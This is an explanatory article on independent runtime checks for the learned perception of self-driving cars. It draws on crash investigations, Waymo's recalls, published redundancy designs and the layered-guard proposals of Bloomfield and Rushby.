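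A LiDAR check could plausibly have prevented the Delray Beach crash. The truck was moving at about 11 mph, and the car hit it about 13 metres behind its front end. If the truck's speed was constant, it had been in the car's lane for about 2.6 seconds, so the car was roughly 80 metres away when the truck entered the lane. At a deceleration of 7.5 m/s², the car needed 63 metres to stop. A sensor with a range of 75 metres, like the one in Waymo's recordings, would have left a few metres for processing before the car had to brake. The proof behind Perception Simplex does not cover crossing traffic, so it would not have guaranteed that the car stopped in time. The check would also have needed to measure height correctly, since the space under the trailer was open but too low for the car.

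The crash in Mountain View, California, in March 2018 was an even clearer case for an existence check, because the obstacle was stationary. A Tesla Model X steered out of its lane into the triangular area between a highway and an exit. It lost track of the car it had been following and began to accelerate from 62 mph towards its set speed of 75 mph. It was then about 114 metres from a crash attenuator, a device that cushions impacts with the end of a concrete barrier, and could have stopped in about 51 metres. Instead, it reached 71 mph and hit the attenuator, killing the driver. According to the NTSB, Tesla's warning and braking systems could recognise only vehicles. After the crash, Tesla added a collision-avoidance function called "Drivable Space".

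### Two sensors that had to agree

A cross-check treats an obstacle reported by only one channel as a reason to brake. The emergency braking in the Florida crashes also compared two sensors, but used the comparison to limit braking. In the Delray Beach crash, the car would brake only if both radar and camera detected a threat. In the Williston crash, the same condition applied to any object that the camera could not classify as a vehicle.

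Suppose, with invented numbers, that a camera misses one dangerous obstacle in ten, a radar misses one in five, and their errors are independent. Suppose also that each sensor gives a false alarm once in 1,000 demands.

| Rule for braking | Dangerous obstacles missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Both sensors must report an obstacle | 28% | 1 in 1 million demands |
| Either sensor is enough | 2% | about 2 in 1,000 demands |

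Requiring both sensors to agree makes needless braking rare, but the system then fails whenever either sensor fails. That may be a reasonable compromise when an attentive person is driving and the automatic brake is only a backup, but it is a poor one when the driver has stopped watching, as the NTSB believes happened in both Florida crashes.

After the Williston crash, the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, tested the emergency braking of a Tesla Model S and a Mercedes C300. Neither car responded effectively to vehicles crossing its path. None of the companies NHTSA contacted had designed their systems, up to the 2016 models, to brake for such vehicles.

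Checking the car's position against a map, another simple measurement, could have helped in both cases. Tesla's manual restricted automatic steering to highways with controlled access, but a five-mile stretch at Delray Beach had 34 side roads and driveways. The car could have used the map to determine that it was outside its operational design domain. After Williston, the NTSB had recommended restricting such systems to the conditions they were designed for. Tesla replied during a later investigation that limits of this kind did not apply to driver assistance, because the driver decides where to use it.

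### Why four crashes do not give a scope

Three of the four cars failed to detect a solid obstacle, but this does not show that an existence check could reveal three-quarters of dangerous errors, because Bansal and colleagues included only fatal crashes with public investigation reports. They believe that the other fatal crashes follow the same pattern, but could not establish this without such reports.

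A sample of fatal crashes also overrepresents some errors, because driving into a trailer at 70 mph is likely to kill someone, while misreading a traffic sign often does no harm. The crashes date from 2016 to 2019, and the three Teslas had no LiDAR to help their main channel find obstacles. A modern robotaxi that uses LiDAR in its main channel may miss fewer obstacles, so a larger share of its errors may be ones that a distance measurement cannot reveal.

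### Errors about meaning

One such error occurred in San Francisco on 2 October 2023. A human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her in front of a robotaxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi braked, ran over her and stopped. Its software then wrongly classified the collision as a side impact. The car tried to pull over and dragged her about 6 metres.

An obstacle check that covered only the road ahead would not have prevented this second movement, because a LiDAR on the roof cannot detect a person under the car and the road ahead could have been clear. The software needed to identify what kind of collision had just happened. A sensor under the car or a simple rule to stay still after any serious impact might have helped. Cruise recalled 950 cars in November 2023 and changed their software so that they stay stopped in such cases.

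Waymo's robotaxis drove past ramp closure signs into freeway construction zones more than a dozen times in California and Arizona, starting in early April 2026 (Insurance Journal, *Waymo Recalls Thousands of Robotaxis Over Risk of Entering Construction Zones*, 2026). Quartz (2026) dates the earliest incident to 11 April in Phoenix, where five more followed on 19 April. Waymo restricted its freeway driving in May. In June it issued a recall covering 3,871 vehicles (NHTSA, 2026).

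A closed lane can be empty, so a LiDAR check may correctly detect no obstacle there. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo gave two possible causes for the behaviour. The software might fail to recognise the construction zone, or it might give too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway. The second is a planning error, so even perfect perception would not prevent it.

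Perception software can detect a solid object and still miss what it means. Suppose police cars are holding back traffic at a road closure and a robotaxi steers around them. Its software has detected the cars but not recognized that they are there to stop it, so an existence check would raise no alarm.

Distance measurements could not have revealed the freeway closures, but comparing the car's position with the road authority's list of closures might have. Some of the construction zones in the spring incidents were planned in advance, and a small program could have made this comparison without interpreting any signs. It would have needed an accurate, current list, and it could not have detected an emergency closure.

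### Sorting Waymo's recalls

The American Bazaar's *Waymo recalls nearly 4000 robotaxis over risk of entering highway construction zones* (2026) counts the June recall as Waymo's sixth. The table groups all six by whether a simple measurement could have helped.

| Recall | What the cars did | Could an easy measurement have helped? |
|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | Two cars hit the same pickup truck, which was being towed at an angle | Probably, by detecting a solid object in the path |
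| June 2024 | A car hit a utility pole in an alley | Probably, for the same reason |
| May 2025 | Cars hit gates, chains and similar barriers | Often, but a thin chain is hard to detect |
| December 2025 | Cars passed stopped school buses | Not by measuring distance, because the car must understand the bus's signals |
| May 2026 | Cars drove onto flooded roads | Possibly, by measuring water depth or detecting missing road readings |
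| June 2026 | Cars entered closed freeway construction zones | Not by measuring distance, but possibly by using a list of closures |

The first two cases resemble Tempe more than Williston. Waymo attributed the collisions with the pickup to a wrong prediction of how the towed vehicle would move. In the pole collision, the software had given too little weight to the damage a collision would cause. Neither explanation is evidence that the main channel failed to detect the object. A check that looks only for objects the main channel missed might not have triggered in either case, while one that brakes for anything solid in the path would have had a good chance of preventing the collisions.

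The kinds of error a check can catch therefore depend on its rule as well as its measurement. The same LiDAR routine can catch more kinds of dangerous error if it is allowed to overrule the main channel about objects that both have detected. But it will then also raise more false alarms, because the main channel is often right to continue. For example, the main channel may have correctly detected that the pickup ahead is moving away, or correctly classified the object in the road as a plastic bag.

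The chains show a physical limit of laser sensing. Neighbouring beams that are half a degree apart vertically are about 9 cm apart at a distance of 10 metres, so a horizontal chain 2 cm thick can hang between them without reflecting any pulses. A gate is much easier to detect because it has a larger surface.

Flooding is harder to classify. Still water can reflect laser pulses away from the sensor, so a check that requires a reading from every patch of road, like the one by Guajardo and colleagues, might raise an alarm. But muddy or rough water may return enough light to look like a flat road, and a reading from the water's surface doesn't show how deep it is.

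These six cases cannot give a rate, because each recall describes a defect that may have caused one incident or many. Waymo's recalls also include only problems that became known, and they leave out dangerous errors that another part of the car corrected in time.

### Independent channels in deployed designs

Some companies already build separate perception channels, though not always simple ones. Electronics360's *System redundancy in self-driving cars* (2021) describes a design by Mobileye, which develops driving systems. One channel uses only cameras, and the other uses radar and LiDAR. Each has to detect everything the car needs to know about its surroundings and build its own model of them. The camera channel is the main one, and the other is a backup.

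Unlike sensor fusion, Mobileye's design keeps the two sets of sensors separate until each has produced its own model. The second channel does the whole perception task, unlike the checks described so far, so in principle it could detect misclassified and ghost objects as well as missing ones. But the radar and LiDAR channel is itself complex, and it cannot detect the colour of a traffic light. The argument that two such channels make failure extremely rare assumes that their failures are independent.

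Zoox, a robotaxi company owned by Amazon, describes a separate collision-avoidance system that runs beside the main driving software, checks the planned path for obstacles and can stop the vehicle. This design is closer to a simple check and resembles the guards that Bloomfield and Rushby favour.

### What emergency braking has achieved

Automatic emergency braking is by far the most common independent check, although it usually checks a human driver. NHTSA distinguishes between adding braking force when the driver brakes too gently to avoid a crash and applying the brakes when the driver does nothing.

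Large studies of real crashes show that emergency braking has a substantial benefit. In 2025, the Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety, in which carmakers share data with the US government, reported that it had reduced crashes into the vehicle ahead by 46% in cars from the 2015 to 2017 model years and by 52% in those from 2021 to 2023.

The benefit for pedestrians is smaller and depends on the light. Jessica Cicchino of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group funded by insurers, found in 2022 that cars with pedestrian detection had 27% fewer pedestrian crashes. But she found no difference in the dark on unlit roads. Darkness makes pedestrians hard to see for both the driver and the car's camera, so the two can fail together.

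These percentages are not estimates of coverage for a self-driving car. People often hit the vehicle ahead because they are looking elsewhere, and radar easily detects a large vehicle in plain view. A perception network does not get distracted, so the obstacles it misses are more likely to be unusual or partly hidden. A braking system that prevents half of the crashes caused by human drivers could therefore prevent a much smaller share of those caused by perception errors.

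Emergency braking systems also raise false alarms. In February 2022, NHTSA opened an investigation into about 1.7 million Hondas after 278 drivers complained that their cars had braked with nothing in the way. The number of complaints does not give a false-alarm rate, because many drivers never report such events.

### What the companies publish

Companies publish descriptions of their designs and safety figures for the whole vehicle. Waymo, for example, has published analyses in which its cars were involved in far fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. These analyses are strong evidence about the whole vehicle, but they do not show how much any one safeguard contributed, because a journey counts as safe whether the main channel was right throughout or a backup corrected it at the last moment.

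Outsiders would need to know how many dangerous errors the main channel made, how many timely alarms and false alarms the check raised, and how far the vehicles drove to calculate coverage and a false-alarm rate. Neither Waymo's recall filings nor the published descriptions of Mobileye's and Zoox's designs discussed here give these counts.

Mobileye's arrangement would be well suited to collecting data on perception errors, because the company could record every disagreement between its two channels, each of which builds a complete model of the same scene. People or a more accurate offline system could then determine which channel was right. To find failures shared by both channels, which disagreements would not reveal, the company would also have to examine crashes, near misses and a sample of ordinary driving in which neither channel raised an alarm.

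## What safety engineers will claim for a cross-check

Companies do not publish the counts that would show a check's coverage, so whoever approves a self-driving system has to decide which claims the available evidence can support. Robin Bloomfield of City St George's, University of London, and John Rushby of SRI International, a research institute in California, answer this question in detail in a report they updated in June 2025. They recommend guards around learned components but would let engineers claim much more for some guards than for others.

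Engineers who assure conventional critical software need to know how it works, how it fails and why it has the required properties. Nobody has this knowledge of a large neural network, and testing covers only a fraction of the situations it may meet. In their October 2025 position paper, *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, Bloomfield and Rushby therefore advise treating learned components as untrusted black boxes and checking them from outside while the system runs. They want engineers to aim for "safe use of AI" instead of "safe AI".

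An earlier paper calls this the dependability perspective. The alternative, the trustworthiness perspective, holds that developers can gain some assurance about the learned component itself by analysing, testing or restricting it. In *Models are Central to AI Assurance*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) see merit in both and describe a spectrum between them, though their own work stays near the dependability end.

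### Crude guards and smooth guards

Bloomfield and Rushby's simplest guard resembles automatic emergency braking. It combines a basic sensor, such as radar, with control laws derived from the vehicle's physics, and has no learned parts. Engineers can give strong assurance for it within a "micro-ODD", a small part of the operational design domain, such as forward collisions on highways at less than 80 mph. The theorem behind Perception Simplex supports the same type of claim.

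Such a guard cannot tell a cardboard box from a concrete block, so it has to brake for both. It also waits until braking is urgent, because acting earlier would cause too many needless stops. A guard with learned perception could recognise a hazard sooner and respond gently, for example by easing off the accelerator. But its designers could not explain why its description of the road is right, so it could not have strong assurance either.

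Bloomfield and Rushby allow AI-based checkers, because perception is difficult without AI, but ask that these be diverse and "demonstrably more reliable than the systems they monitor". A less reliable checker can still reduce risk if its misses are unrelated to the network's, and greater reliability does not by itself show coverage. By the rule used earlier for accident-free driving, about 30,000 demands without a failure would show that a checker fails less than once in 10,000 demands. But a network that fails once in 10,000 demands would fail only about three times in such a test, so the test would provide little evidence of how the checker performs when the network is wrong.

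### Why the guard needs its own picture of the road

A self-driving car's software has a perception system, which turns sensor data into a model of the road and everything on it, and an action system, which uses that model to decide what to do. Bloomfield and Rushby compare eight architectures for guarding such a system.

A guard is easiest to add after the action system. It simulates each proposed action against the model and blocks any that ends in a collision. Engineers can write this guard as conventional software and assure it to a high level, but it does not check whether the model is correct.

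Suppose a car is travelling at 50 km/h and its perception system misses a pedestrian 30 metres ahead. The model contains an empty lane, so the action system proposes to continue. The guard simulates this action in the same model, finds no collision and approves it, and the car hits the pedestrian. The guard's code worked correctly, and better programming could not make it catch missed obstacles, because it checks actions against a model that omits them.

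The guard can still catch bad decisions. For example, when a Waymo vehicle hit a utility pole, a guard using the same model as the planner could have rejected the plan if that model included the pole.

To protect against a missed pedestrian, a car needs a second model of its surroundings, built by a separate perception system. The second model helps only if the software uses it to test the main one. Suppose a car has a complete standby system with its own sensors, model and guard, and switches to it only when the main system's guard rejects the main plan. If the pedestrian appears only in the standby model, the main guard finds nothing wrong, because it checks the main plan against the main model, and the car doesn't switch.

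Software can compare the two lists of objects, or it can test the main system's plan against the second model. Testing the plan should cause fewer alarms, because the two models will often disagree about a parked car or a distant cyclist that doesn't affect the plan. Perception Simplex combines the two methods.

If both perception systems are learned, neither has strong assurance, and the car has no sure way to tell which is right when they disagree. It can always take the more cautious course, but then it responds to the false alarms of both. How much this matters depends on the response. Braking hard at every disagreement could be dangerous, while slowing by 10 km/h mostly just delays the car.

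### A ladder of layers

Nuclear plants combine smooth guards with crude ones by protecting the reactor in layers, so that a milder system corrects most problems before the emergency shutdown has to act. Bloomfield and Rushby propose a similar layered design for cars, with a safety system between the primary system and the emergency system.

Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of an object lying in the road. The primary system classifies it as a cardboard box and prepares to drive over it. If the only backup were an emergency system, the car would continue until it was close to the object, then brake violently because the emergency system had detected an unclassified obstruction. A safety system could detect a possible hazard much earlier and make the car change lanes "just in case".

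| Layer | How it perceives the road | Response to the object | What engineers would claim for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primary system | full learned perception | drives over it | good driving, but no assured safety |
| Safety system | simpler learned perception, different from the primary system's | changes lanes early | fewer demands on the emergency system |
| Emergency system | simple sensor, no learned parts | brakes hard at the last moment | no collisions within its micro-ODD |

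If the object is an empty box, the primary system was right, and both the lane change and the emergency stop are false alarms. But an unnecessary lane change on a quiet road does far less harm than an emergency stop.

The last column of the table matters most for a safety case. Because the safety system uses machine learning, Bloomfield and Rushby don't rely on it to show that the car is safe. They think it reasonable to suppose that it will fail "somewhat independently" of the primary system, and they rely on it only to make emergencies rarer.

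An invented example shows why they limit the claim this way. Suppose the primary system heads for an obstacle 1,000 times in a million kilometres, and the emergency system alone would prevent all but one of the collisions. A safety system that resolves 900 of the 1,000 cases early leaves 100 for the emergency system. If the emergency system still failed on one case in 1,000, collisions would fall from one to 0.1 per million kilometres.

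But the safety system will tend to resolve the easy cases. The one obstacle that the emergency system misses, perhaps a dark object in heavy rain, may well be among the 100 cases that remain. If so, the emergency system fails on one case in 100, and there is still one collision per million kilometres, even though the safety system has removed 90% of the violent stops.

The fall in emergency stops is also much easier to demonstrate than a fall in collisions. Testers could show a drop from 1,000 stops to 100 within a few tens of thousands of kilometres, but they would need many millions to show a drop from one collision to 0.1.

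Even the modest claim needs careful design, because the layers can interfere with each other. If the safety system changes lanes just as the emergency system starts to brake, the combination could be worse than either response alone. Bloomfield and Rushby say engineers must generally develop all the layers together, so that differences between them don't keep interrupting the journey. Engineers must also preserve the diversity that the safety argument depends on, they say.

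They are most cautious about diversity. They have little doubt that systems with diverse components are generally more reliable than single-channel systems, but they consider it difficult to show that diversity helps in a particular case, and by how much. In similar advice from the TIGARS project, Bloomfield and colleagues recommend diversity and safety monitors to reduce the trust that a learned component needs. They tell developers not to assume that failures are independent, to use experimental data on correlation where possible, and to weigh the gain against the added complexity and the new openings for attackers.

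### Several backups for narrow conditions

An emergency system with strong assurance for forward collisions on highways has none for a child running out between parked cars. Widening its micro-ODD would make it more complex, which would weaken the assurance. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest adding more emergency systems instead, each simple and assured for its own narrow conditions.

Running all the backups at once would multiply the false alarms, since one tuned for city traffic might brake for every sign and barrier beside a highway. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore add a selector that switches between backups or disables those that don't suit the current conditions. The selector would probably need machine learning to recognise the conditions, but Bloomfield and Rushby think this task is simple enough that the methods of the trustworthiness perspective may give adequate assurance.

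The selector limits how many missed obstacles the backups can catch. Suppose, for illustration, that the city backup catches 99% of the obstacles the primary system misses within its micro-ODD, and that the selector has the right backup switched on for 98% of them. If the two failures are unrelated, the car catches about 97%. Even a perfect backup would raise this only to 98%. The selector might also fail in the same conditions that confuse the primary system, such as an unfamiliar road layout at night. Leaving a backup on whenever the selector is unsure would reduce this danger but cause more false alarms.

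One clear advantage of narrow conditions is that someone has to write them down. *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?* (2025) surveys published guarantees for systems that combine software with physical machinery. It found that the safety guarantees rest mainly on assumptions about how the system is modelled, and that only a small portion of the assumptions concern perception. A guarantee that leaves out the sensors' coverage, delay, noise and detection rate is more likely to fail when conditions change. A backup whose claim begins "stationary obstacles, clear air, below 60 km/h" partly avoids this problem, provided that the car can detect when the air is no longer clear.

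### Objections to a simple emergency guard

Forward collision is one of many hazards. Bloomfield and Rushby cite Mehmed and colleagues for a list of 37 accident categories, which goes back to a study for NHTSA. *Pre-Crash Scenario Typology for Crash Avoidance Research* (Najm, Smith and Yanagisawa, 2007) sorts about 5.9 million police-reported crashes from 2004 by what the vehicles were doing just beforehand. The table gives the five most frequent categories, with percentages calculated from the published counts and a rough judgement in the last column.

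| Situation before the crash | Crashes | Share of all crashes | Would braking for an obstacle ahead help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle ahead has stopped | 975,000 | 16% | usually |
| Driver loses control without a prior manoeuvre | 529,000 | 9% | rarely |
| Vehicle turns at a junction without signals | 435,000 | 7% | sometimes |
| Vehicle ahead slows down | 428,000 | 7% | usually |
| Vehicle leaves the road without a prior manoeuvre | 334,000 | 6% | rarely |

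Counting crashes makes a forward guard look more useful than measuring harm does. Najm and colleagues also estimated the functional years lost, a measure of harm from death and lasting injury. Crashes into a stopped vehicle account for about 9% of those years, roughly half their share of crashes. Loss of control accounts for 17%, about twice its share of crashes.

These figures support the objection that a safety claim about forward collisions leaves most kinds of crash untouched. They do not show how much a check on learned perception would cover, because they describe human drivers in 2004, including crashes involving distraction, alcohol and skidding, and they classify situations instead of perception errors. Several backups would partly answer the objection, and a separate one for each of the 37 categories would not be necessary. Judging by their names, about a third of the categories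 involve something in front of the vehicle, such as another vehicle, a pedestrian, a cyclist, an animal or an object, and one guard might cover many of these.

Abrupt braking can itself be dangerous. Bloomfield and Rushby list the complaints against an emergency guard: it may brake when conditions are outside its micro-ODD, when the primary system was already planning to steer around the obstacle, or so hard that a driver behind runs into the car, even though a small, earlier reduction in speed would have been enough. They reply that the ladder leaves fewer occasions for violent braking. This is a sound reply for real obstacles that a safety system can deal with in time, but it helps less when an emergency system brakes for a nonexistent obstacle because of its own sensor noise, since changing lanes early does not prevent false detections.

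A second learned model adds another source of false alarms, because the two models will disagree more often than either is dangerously wrong. The answer again depends on giving the learned middle layer only mild powers. Whether that is enough has to be measured, and the false-alarm rates reported so far cannot settle it because they come from simulators and small recordings.

Bloomfield and Rushby also present an argument for simple guards. A crash can begin in many ways, but a car has only a few possible responses in the last second, such as braking or swerving. A simple guard may therefore be enough, because it may not need to know which of the 37 situations the car is in.

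The argument is strongest at low speed in a city, where stopping is nearly always safe and a pedestrian, a pram and a fallen branch all need the same response. It is weaker on a motorway with a lorry close behind, or on a level crossing, where stopping may be the worst choice. Having few responses also makes it easier for the guard to choose one, but the guard still has to detect the danger in time for the response to help. A forward-facing sensor gets little warning of a vehicle about to run a red light from a side street.

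### Making the learned component itself trustworthy

Other engineers focus more on the learned component. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of AI that acts through physical machines, notes that some studies emphasise the model's robustness and others emphasise safeguards that operate while the system runs.

Mandar Pitale of NVIDIA, Alireza Abbaspour of Qualcomm and Devesh Upadhyay of Saab would build the checks into the network's own software. In *Inherent Diverse Redundant Safety Mechanisms for AI-based Software Elements in Automotive Applications* (2024), they review detectors of unfamiliar inputs, estimates of uncertainty and other ways to catch a network that is confidently wrong. They propose running several at once and using a majority vote or a plausibility check to decide whether to accept the network's output. For diversity, they look for methods that use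 different mathematical formulas. They exclude methods such as temperature scaling that only adjust or reinterpret the network's usual confidence scores, because these cannot provide separate votes.

This approach needs no extra sensor, and it can react to a misclassified child, which an existence check cannot. But voters that use different formulas can still fail together, because they all work on the same image and the same network. If a pedestrian leaves no trace in the network's hidden layers, every voter may classify the scene as normal. When Dario and colleagues tested three runway monitors together, the combination missed about half of the errors.

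*Effective and reflective assurance for AI-based autonomy* (Burton, Zou and Shahbeigi Roudposhti, 2025) is a more recent defence of assurance for AI. Its goal is for autonomous systems to reach a level of integrity comparable to that of conventional safety-critical systems. It traces the causes of uncertainty in the safety arguments and looks for extensions to conventional methods that would reduce that uncertainty. It claims only that combining these extensions in one framework "may go some way" to reducing the gaps.

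The disagreement is partly about timing. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend layers of guards for the near term but regard assured perception as the important long-term challenge. One possible route they describe is predictive processing, in which the software uses its current model of the road to predict what the sensors should measure next, then corrects the model when the measurements differ. Most perception software instead works backwards from an image to the objects that caused it.

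If the model contains an empty lane, for example, the software predicts laser reflections from the road surface 30 metres ahead. If reflections from a pedestrian's body arrive instead, the large difference triggers a slower, more careful examination of the scene. The check thus becomes part of perception. The method still depends on the sensor, because a pedestrian who returned no reflections might produce only a small difference. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest the method as a direction for research.

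### From guard to safety case

Engineers who use these arguments in a safety case have to turn them into specific claims. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) prepared templates of such cases for Dstl, the British defence research laboratory. Their template for a safety monitor combines three guards, one each for the environment, the system's health and its behaviour. Engineers also have to list the case's defeaters, which are reasons why a claim might be false or inadequately supported, and then answer them or admit the remaining doubt.

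For an obstacle check, the claim might be that the car will not hit a stationary obstacle at least half a metre high when driving below 60 km/h in clear air. Plausible defeaters include the following:

- The main channel and the check use the same LiDAR.
- A filter that removes noise also removes small obstacles.
- The test obstacles were easier to detect than those the network misses.
- The developers have retrained the network since they measured coverage.

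Verifying the algorithm does not by itself resolve any of these issues. Using separate sensors would remove the shared LiDAR, and testing the whole routine could reveal a bad filter. Resolving the last two issues requires data on the network's real failures, so a team without such data could defend the claim about the check but not a figure for its coverage.

The people who accept the risk also have to understand what the claim leaves out. Bloomfield (2026), in *Understanding*, uses a principle from British nuclear regulation to argue that decision makers should understand the relevant risks well enough to accept responsibility for them. He worries that automated tools will produce safety documents that look coherent but that nobody understands. He proposes that each participant write a personal statement of what they understand, which others can challenge. For instance, a manager who signs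 off an obstacle check with a 99% detection rate should be able to explain why its coverage may be only half that.

### What standards ask about independence

UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, requires a structured safety case. Bloomfield and colleagues class it as an outcome-based standard, one that sets high-level objectives without prescribing exactly how to show that a system meets them. A developer who relies on two independent channels must therefore argue for their independence in the safety case. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, UL 4600 also requires safety performance indicators, which measure whether the claims still hold in operation. A developer could use the number of disagreements between the two channels, or of emergency stops per thousand kilometres, as an indicator.

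ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, covers AI in road vehicles and builds on ISO 26262, the general standard for the safety of electronics in cars. Under ISO 26262, developers who split a safety requirement between redundant elements must show that the elements are sufficiently independent by analysing failures that could affect both. This analysis can expose a shared power supply, a shared sensor or an error that spreads from one element to the other. It does not by itself measure how often a camera network and a LiDAR routine both miss the same pedestrian when nothing has broken.

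ISO 26262 also defines a safety mechanism broadly, as a technical solution that detects faults and mitigates or tolerates them, or controls or avoids failures. Pitale and colleagues read this as allowing mechanisms both inside and outside the AI software, so the definition does not settle the dispute over where to put the checks.

Bloomfield and Rushby note that the 2017 version of ASTM F3269, a standard for drones whose software is too complex to certify by the usual methods, endorses runtime guards. This supports the basic architecture, but a guard that meets the standard can still share a weakness with the function it monitors if both depend on the same view of the ground.

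### What developers reported doing

Researchers at West Virginia University and NASA asked developers how they monitored autonomous components in operation, and 34 answered (Goseva-Popstojanova, Hood and colleagues, 2025, *On the Practices of Autonomous Systems Development*). The most common method, at 29%, was checking whether variables stayed within their expected ranges. Monitoring requirements came next at 21%, and 16% of respondents reported cross-checking that commanded actions had their intended results.

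The last figure, 16%, may be a share of all the answers, since respondents could choose several methods and no whole number of people out of 34 comes to 16% (five would be 15% and six would be 18%). If so, the proportion of respondents who used the method was higher.

The survey also covers a different kind of check, which measures whether the vehicle did what the software commanded, such as turning five degrees. This can detect a jammed actuator, but it would not detect a problem if the car steered as commanded towards a pedestrian its network had missed.

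Goseva-Popstojanova and colleagues published the survey in 2025 but collected the answers between April and June 2019. Space was the largest field, with 40% of respondents, and 9% worked on cars. Only 12% of the autonomous components used machine learning, and most of the rest used rules, planning software or statistical filters. The researchers are repeating the survey to see how practice has changed.
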